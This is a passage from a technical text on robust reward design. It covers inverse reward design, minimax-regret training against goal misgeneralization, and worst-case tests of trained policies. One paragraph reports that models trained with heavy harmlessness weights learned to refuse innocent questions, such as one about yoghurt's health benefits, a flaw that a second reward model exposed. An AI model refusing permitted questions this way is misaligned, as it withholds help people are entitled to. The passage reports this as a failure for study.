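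### Inferring the intended reward from the written one

A designer who has written down a reward has already provided evidence about the intended one, even if the written reward is faulty. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that the designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ is

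$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, an updated probability distribution over the true weights. Computing it exactly would require planning for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling such rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour under the written reward as expert demonstrations.

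Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward the designer writes, and the written reward provides no evidence about the weight on lava. If the prior treats lava as equally likely to be good or bad, the mean weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it. Their method instead samples weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst case over the sample. This is the same game over weights, with a weight set derived from the written reward and the training map.

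On test maps with 5 per cent lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that optimised the written reward directly. This was also true in a harder version with no lava feature, where the robot received 50 raw observation values for each cell. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because lava could be classified as the target.

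The planning step needed two adjustments that also matter for the weight game. The worst case depends on where the features' zero point is set, so the robot has to measure reward from some reference point. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features from the training map worked best. They also found that choosing the worst weights separately at each step was more reliable than choosing one weight vector for the whole route. They suspect this is because a single sampled vector rarely has the worst weight for every terrain at once. A weight set built from samples is therefore likely to miss some of the corners.

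The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer in such cases. Their method also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the features and that the designer's errors have no systematic bias, so the weights don't have to be exactly correct, but the components still have to be adequate.

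### An adversary that chooses the training environments

A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of its maze. Going to the corner then earns almost as much in training as going to the cheese. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this failure, in which a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their adversary chooses the mazes, while the reward stays fixed.

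Ordinary training provably allows the failure. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. This policy counts as a success when $\alpha$ is no larger than the training error $\varepsilon$. Minimax regret training rules it out. Because a policy observes the maze, some policy is optimal in every maze and has zero regret. Training with this objective to within an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore leaves a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of mazes.

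This proof does not carry over to unknown weights. The learner in the three-policy example cannot observe the weights, so every policy has some regret, and the lowest it can achieve is 4/9. A model that receives the weights in its prompt is closer to the mouse's situation.

The experiments used three grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes pursued the wrong goal unless it conflicted with the right one in about 10 per cent of the mazes in two worlds, or about 1 per cent in the third. The regret-based methods collect mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all of these methods succeeded when the goals conflicted in 1 per cent of the mazes. The most flexible method also edits the mazes it has collected. When given the best possible return in each maze, it succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share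 of conflicting mazes tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

Without that knowledge, it estimated the best return as the highest the agent had achieved in the maze. With this estimate, it did worse than training on random mazes in the most complex world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely got high returns by chance, so the estimates missed much of the regret in those mazes. The same error can affect regret over weights. If the training run for one component stops early, its $V_k^*$ is too low, and the learner neglects that component.

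In plain worst-case training, the adversary looked for mazes with the lowest return. About 80 per cent of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary mazes, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes. This resembles a weight player putting all the weight on a reward component that no policy can satisfy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes where the goals conflict. Their method addresses situations that are rare in training, so if the reward is wrong in those situations, the method will teach the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

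### Testing the finished policy

For any of these criteria, the first test is to freeze the policy and estimate its value vector on fresh runs. The designer can use this vector to compute the payoff under any weights, and can find the worst case by checking each corner of the weight set. If the set includes every possible weighting, the worst case is the lowest component. This test shows whether the policy is poorly protected against wrong weights, but it cannot detect a component that measures the wrong thing.

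The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If four components have the same true total and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate is about 0.1 below the truth on average. The designer can avoid this bias by using half of the runs to find the worst component and the other half to estimate its total.

Sampling other weights, including some outside the weight set, shows whether the worst case is typical. In the three-policy example, policy A earns more than the equilibrium mixture under 56 per cent of uniformly drawn weights. Sampling is a poor way to find the worst case itself, because it rarely draws extreme weights. With five components, only about one uniform draw in 2,000 puts more than 90 per cent of the weight on a single component.

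If the designer also trains the best policy for each sampled weight vector, the test measures regret. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* calls a closely related quantity an "option-value loss", meaning what a system loses by committing to one weighting before the objective is known. When the weights are drawn uniformly, the best policy for each draw averages 0.678, compared with 0.5 for A, 0.456 for the minimax regret policy and 0.444 for the equilibrium mixture. Learning the weights before choosing a policy would therefore raise the average by 0.178 over A, the best fixed policy.

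To test for missing components, the designer can leave out each component in turn, retrain, and compare the new policy's score on the omitted component with the reference policy's. In the earlier example with a forgotten third component, this test would have given a score of −0.61, when a policy scoring 0.5 was available with almost no loss on the other components. Passing is only indirect evidence about components nobody has thought of, which may behave quite differently.

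A second reward model for the same component can expose a fault in the first. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored its models' responses this way. At high weights on harmlessness, the models had learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The reward model used in training had rewarded these refusals, but the second one penalised them. But two reward models can share a fault, so people should also read a sample of the responses.

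The designer can test how much the result depends on the choice of units by rescaling the reward components and solving the game again. In the three-policy example, doubling the second component raises the worst-case learner's probability of A from 0.44 to 0.62, and halving it lowers the probability to 0.29. With saved policies and their value vectors, this calculation takes seconds, though only new training can find policies that training in the old units did not produce. Large changes mean that the units are largely determining the trade-off that the weights were supposed to set, but the test cannot show which units are right.

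The last comparison is with a policy trained on fixed equal weights, using the same algorithm, computation and amount of tuning. In the three-policy example, the equilibrium mixture's return at equal weights is 0.056 (11 per cent) lower, but its worst payoff is 0.444 instead of 0. If the equal-weight policy has nearly the same worst payoff as the equilibrium mixture, the adversary adds little and the designer can leave it out. A fair report gives both numbers for every training run and lists the reward components and their units, because changing these could reverse the result.
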